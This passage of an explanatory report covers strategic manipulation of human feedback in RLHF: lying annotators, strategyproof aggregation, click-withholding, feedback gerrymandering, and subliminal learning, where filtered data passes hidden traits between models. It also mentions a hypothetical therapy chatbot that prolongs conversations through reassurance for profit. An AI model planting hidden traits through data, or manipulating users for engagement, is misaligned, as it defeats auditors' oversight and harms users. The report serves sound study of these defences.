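| | Worth to the brevity annotator | Worth to the examples annotator | Reported total if both are honest | Reported total if she pretends to dislike examples |
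|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Second answer | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The brevity annotator gains 0.25 by lying, and her colleague loses 0.5. The other method maximizes the reward of whoever is worst off. A similar lie works under that method because it makes her look like the person who would suffer most from the first answer.

A single dishonest annotator can do far more damage than this. Suppose answer P is worth 1 to each of nine annotators and nothing to a tenth, while answer Q is worth 0.01 to the tenth and nothing to the others. Answer Q also mentions sport, which none of them cares about. The tenth annotator pretends to love sport so much that Q seems to be worth 9.1 to her. The developer compares the apparent totals, 9.1 for Q and 9 for P, and picks Q, so the true total falls from 9 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction like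 this to prove that a single strategic annotator can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad.

That proof lets one person claim a preference as strong as those of the other nine combined. A developer who scaled everyone's weights to the same overall size would block the lie about sport, but not the one about examples. People can also corrupt feedback just to do damage, and researchers have studied this poisoning and defences that limit its effects.

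Pooling all comparisons into one reward model without tracking who made them, as developers often do, doesn't remove annotators' incentive to steer the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such pooling amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option scores a point for each rival it beats on each ballot. A voter can help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that annotators are strategic agents "once they understand the aggregation rule". It suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, such as choosing the option that beats every other one head to head.

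One paid annotator among hundreds has little influence and often little reason to care about the result. The danger seems greater when the people giving feedback also use the model, or when a group of them can organise.

### What it costs to make lying pointless

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that ensures nobody can gain by lying can do *k* times worse than the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons.

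Suppose ten people have to agree on one voice for a shared assistant. Each has a different favourite, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others. They all share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, while any of the favourites is worth about 1. But if a method picked the compromise, each person would have a reason to claim she couldn't stand it.

The proof treats RLHF as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to this theorem, if at least three options can win and the rule doesn't use chance, the only strategyproof rule is to let one fixed voter decide. In the worst case, that voter's favourite gives the group about a tenth of what it could have had. Choosing the voter at random doesn't help in that case, because every voter has a favourite that the others don't want. A group that agreed would lose nothing by letting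 one person decide.

### A median for reward functions

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a method that is only approximately strategyproof. They call it the pessimistic median:

1. Fit a separate reward function to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights that would be plausible for each annotator, given how few comparisons she made.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators. Do this for every combination of plausible weights.
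4. Choose the policy that does best when judged by whichever of these medians is worst for it.

The main condition is that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Then only the sign of each median weight matters. For instance, the model includes as many examples as it can if most annotators like them, and none if most dislike them. This amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, and nobody can gain by lying in a majority vote between two outcomes.

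Without that condition, an annotator can gain by misreporting her weights, even under the median. Suppose the model has only the two answers in the table, so that more examples always mean less brevity. Three annotators give brevity weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.5, and examples weights of 0.4, 1 and 0.1. The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, so the first answer scores 0.5 and the second 0.45. The first annotator slightly prefers the second answer (0.75 against 0.7). If she claims not to care about examples, their median weight drops to 0.1, the first answer's score falls to 0.35, and the model chooses the second answer. Real answers often involve this trade-off, since a shorter answer usually has less room for examples.

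If the condition holds, the most an annotator can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

$$\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where *n* is the number of comparisons she makes and *d* is the number of features. The factor κ is small if her comparisons cover everything the model might do, and not just what it would do under the best policy. Halving the possible gain therefore takes four times as many comparisons.

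The loss compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} \;+\; \kappa^{*}\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where κ* measures only how well the comparisons cover the best policy. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. If the developer doubles their number, each one has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, which means eight times as many in total.

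The first term shrinks because the proof assumes that the median approaches the average as more people join. That is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority feels strongly. If two thirds of a large population value the jokes at +1 and a third at −10, the median stays at +1 and the average at about −2.7, however many people the developer asks. The results are also purely theoretical and assume linear reward functions, whereas neural reward models are nonlinear.

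Payments can also discourage lying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that charge participants or reward them for truthful answers. One well-known type charges each person for the loss that her report causes the others. The brevity annotator would then pay 0.5 for switching the answer, more than the 0.25 she gains. When nobody can check the truth directly, other schemes pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

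### Withholding a click

Many people who misreport just want an algorithm to stop getting their preferences wrong, not to take something from others. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, gives the example of someone who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Once she starts one of the singer's songs, she keeps listening for a long time. The app is designed to maximize listening time, so it plays her more of the singer.

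Shirali models her as a deliberate system that decides whether to listen and an impulsive system that determines for how long. The deliberate system can teach the app only by refusing the singer's songs, even though it would enjoy them somewhat, so its refusal is altered feedback in this report's terms.

Suppose a calm song is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's is worth 8. If she refuses the singer once, the app can tell what she wants, because listeners who really want the singer never refuse. She gives up 8 now and gains 2 on every later song, so she needs four later songs to break even. Counting the present song, she has to look five songs ahead. Shirali's general condition is that her horizon must be longer than

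$$\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a},$$

where $r_b$ is the value of the content she really wants and $r_a$ that of the tempting content. This is the *critical horizon*. If the singer's songs were worth 9, it would be ten songs, so it gets longer as the temptation gets closer to what she wants.

A listener with a shorter horizon never refuses, and she loses 2 on every song for the rest of the session. How hard the app is to steer also depends on the other users. If enough of them refuse the singer, the app plays calm music by default and this listener doesn't have to do anything.

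Now suppose the app adds a "not now" button, and the small nuisance of pressing it takes 1 away from what she gains. She can use the button to tell the app what she wants, so she no longer has to refuse every one of the singer's songs. But she can't accept them all. If she listens to the singer twice as long as she listens to calm music, the app still profits from playing the singer unless she accepts less than half the time. Accepting just under half gives her about 4 on average, or 3 after subtracting the nuisance of the button. She now gives up 5 instead of 8, and her critical horizon falls from 5 songs to 3.5.

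The general formula is

$$\frac{r_b-(q\,r_a-c)}{r_b-r_a},$$

where *c* is the cost of the signal and *q* is the time she spends on the content she wants, divided by the time she spends on the tempting content. Here *q* is one half. The signal helps only if *c* is less than $q\,r_a$, which is 4 in this case, and it helps more the cheaper it is. In many economic models a signal has to be costly to be believed, but here nobody has a reason to fake it, because a listener who wanted the singer would only get calm music by pressing the button.

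Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how every type of user behaves. Real users and apps have to learn these things, which would probably make steering harder. The same conflict could arise with a therapy chatbot whose company earns more from longer conversations. It could keep people talking by reassuring them, even if this delayed their progress.

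### People already do this

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and had 750 people use it. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the researchers wanted to learn about people's musical tastes. After a warm-up session, each person read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned and then listened again.

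People who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly used listening time. Those who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't, which suggests that they were trying to influence what they would get, and not just doing what the description seemed to ask for.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did this on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked so that the platform wouldn't recommend too many similar ones, and others kept separate accounts for different moods. Cen and colleagues point out that people may behave differently under a different algorithm. If a listener avoids her favourite singer because one app would then recommend too many similar songs, a new app trained on her history will treat the singer as someone she dislikes.

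Cen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Haupt and colleagues that combined a theoretical model with survey evidence. In the model, strategic users exaggerate how they differ from people with other tastes, and this affects minorities in particular.

### Steering with true judgments

Whoever collects the feedback can also steer the model, without anybody lying, by choosing who judges which answer. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each have time to judge one answer. Alice tends to be stricter about health and Bob about politics. If Alice judges the health answer and Bob the political one, both answers are more likely to be labeled "unsafe" than if Alice and Bob swap.

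They tested this with existing judgments of chatbot safety. Each of 104 people judged three answers, and each answer got three judges. One way of assigning judges ignored people's past judgments, while the other used them to pick judges who would probably say "unsafe". With the second, the trained model flagged 72% of new answers as unsafe, up from 16%, in one split of the data, but the share rose only from 0% to 5% in another.

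The researchers used ratings of hazards in road videos to move a model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect disappeared when they assigned each person somebody else's history, so the collector needs to know how particular people tend to judge.

Liu and colleagues also prove how far this can go in principle, using a constructed group of 27 people who compare three options in pairs, with a majority of 15 to 12 on each pair. If each person answers only one comparison, and nine people answer each, a collector who knows their views can produce any pattern of majorities by choosing who answers which. She can even reverse all three majorities, by 6 to 3, using only honest answers.

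In the video test, the gap between models steered up and models steered down fell from 7.0 points to 2.8 when a public procedure that ignored past judgments set half of the assignments. Another rule grouped similar items and set how many each person judged from each group. It also narrowed the gap for videos, but showed no clear benefit for chatbot safety.

### Data that teaches more than it shows

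An auditor who reads every training example may still miss what a model will learn from the data. Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called *subliminal learning* in 2025, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Researchers tell a language model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. A second model trained on the remaining answers often names the owl as its favourite animal.

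Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training an adapter instead of the whole model. The effect vanished in their tests when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt. Before training, it mentioned them in 8.9%.

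Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each set-up and reached a different conclusion. A student trained on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving model named the cat 3% of the time when training changed all its weights, and 87% of the time when it used the smallest LoRA adapter. More data also strengthened the effect, as did penalties that kept the model close to its starting point. LoRA therefore seems to be just one of several restrictions on training that strengthen it. Developers commonly use such restrictions to prevent unwanted side effects.

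The hidden pattern in the numbers may have no meaning a reader could find. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to both models' weights made the effect 1.9 times as large in one model family and 1.3 times as large in another. This suggests that the pattern depends on accidental details of the weights, not on any link between numbers and owls.

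Subliminal learning through numbers is strongest when both models start from the same base model, so it matters most when AI systems write training data or judge answers for closely related models. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) report a result more relevant to human feedback. They started with an ordinary preference dataset and only chose which pairs to keep. A model trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish, and such effects carried over between model families. An honest annotator could have supplied the selected feedback without knowing what it would be used for.

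Other kinds of inspection can still work. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) look for the instruction that would best explain a dataset. They train an artificial prompt to predict the data, then ask the model to put that prompt into words, and keep the wording that predicts the data best. In tests on number lists, 18 of the 20 instructions they recovered named the right animal. The method also worked on selected preference pairs. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often spot traces of the hidden preference in some related datasets made of ordinary text.

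### Should everyone have to report literally?

When many people share one model, requiring everyone to report their true values spares them from guessing what others will report. Without this requirement, people who understand the pooling rule have more influence than those who don't, as Nadia did until her colleagues caught up. The requirement also makes cheating easier to define. If a file contains 20 for B, nobody can tell from the number whether the sender was correcting for the halving or wanted to sell more of B. If people report 10 and the developer makes the correction, others can check the correction.

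Nobody can see whether a report is true. If a developer asks for honesty and then averages the ratings, Ruth and Tom lose by complying while Nadia gains by exaggerating. The developer could choose a method that makes lying pointless, but that can leave the group worse off, as it would the ten people choosing a voice. Some people may also have no true value to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in a particular direction, so collecting more answers wouldn't cancel it out.

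A literal record can also misrepresent people when it captures the wrong thing. If the listener had to respond to each song as it tempted her, the app would accurately record her impulses and keep playing the singer. It is fair to ask her not to game the app only if she has a way to say what she wants, such as the button. Training everybody to answer by the developer's formula would be a poor substitute, because whoever wrote the formula would decide which of people's concerns counted.

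Even when people report their judgments honestly, the collector can still steer the learner by choosing who answers which questions. Liu and colleagues recommend that audits record how the collector assigned people to questions and what she knew about those people, as well as how many judgments each person gave.

Literal reporting still seems the better rule for a shared model, if the developer also limits what people can gain by breaking it. People who steer only their own recommendations need such a rule less, as long as the platform doesn't reuse their clicks to train a model for everybody. The developer of a shared model should publish how she pools the reports so that people can check her work. If she averages them, publishing the method also shows people how to exploit it, but if she takes the median, Nadia still has no reason to report anything but 70.
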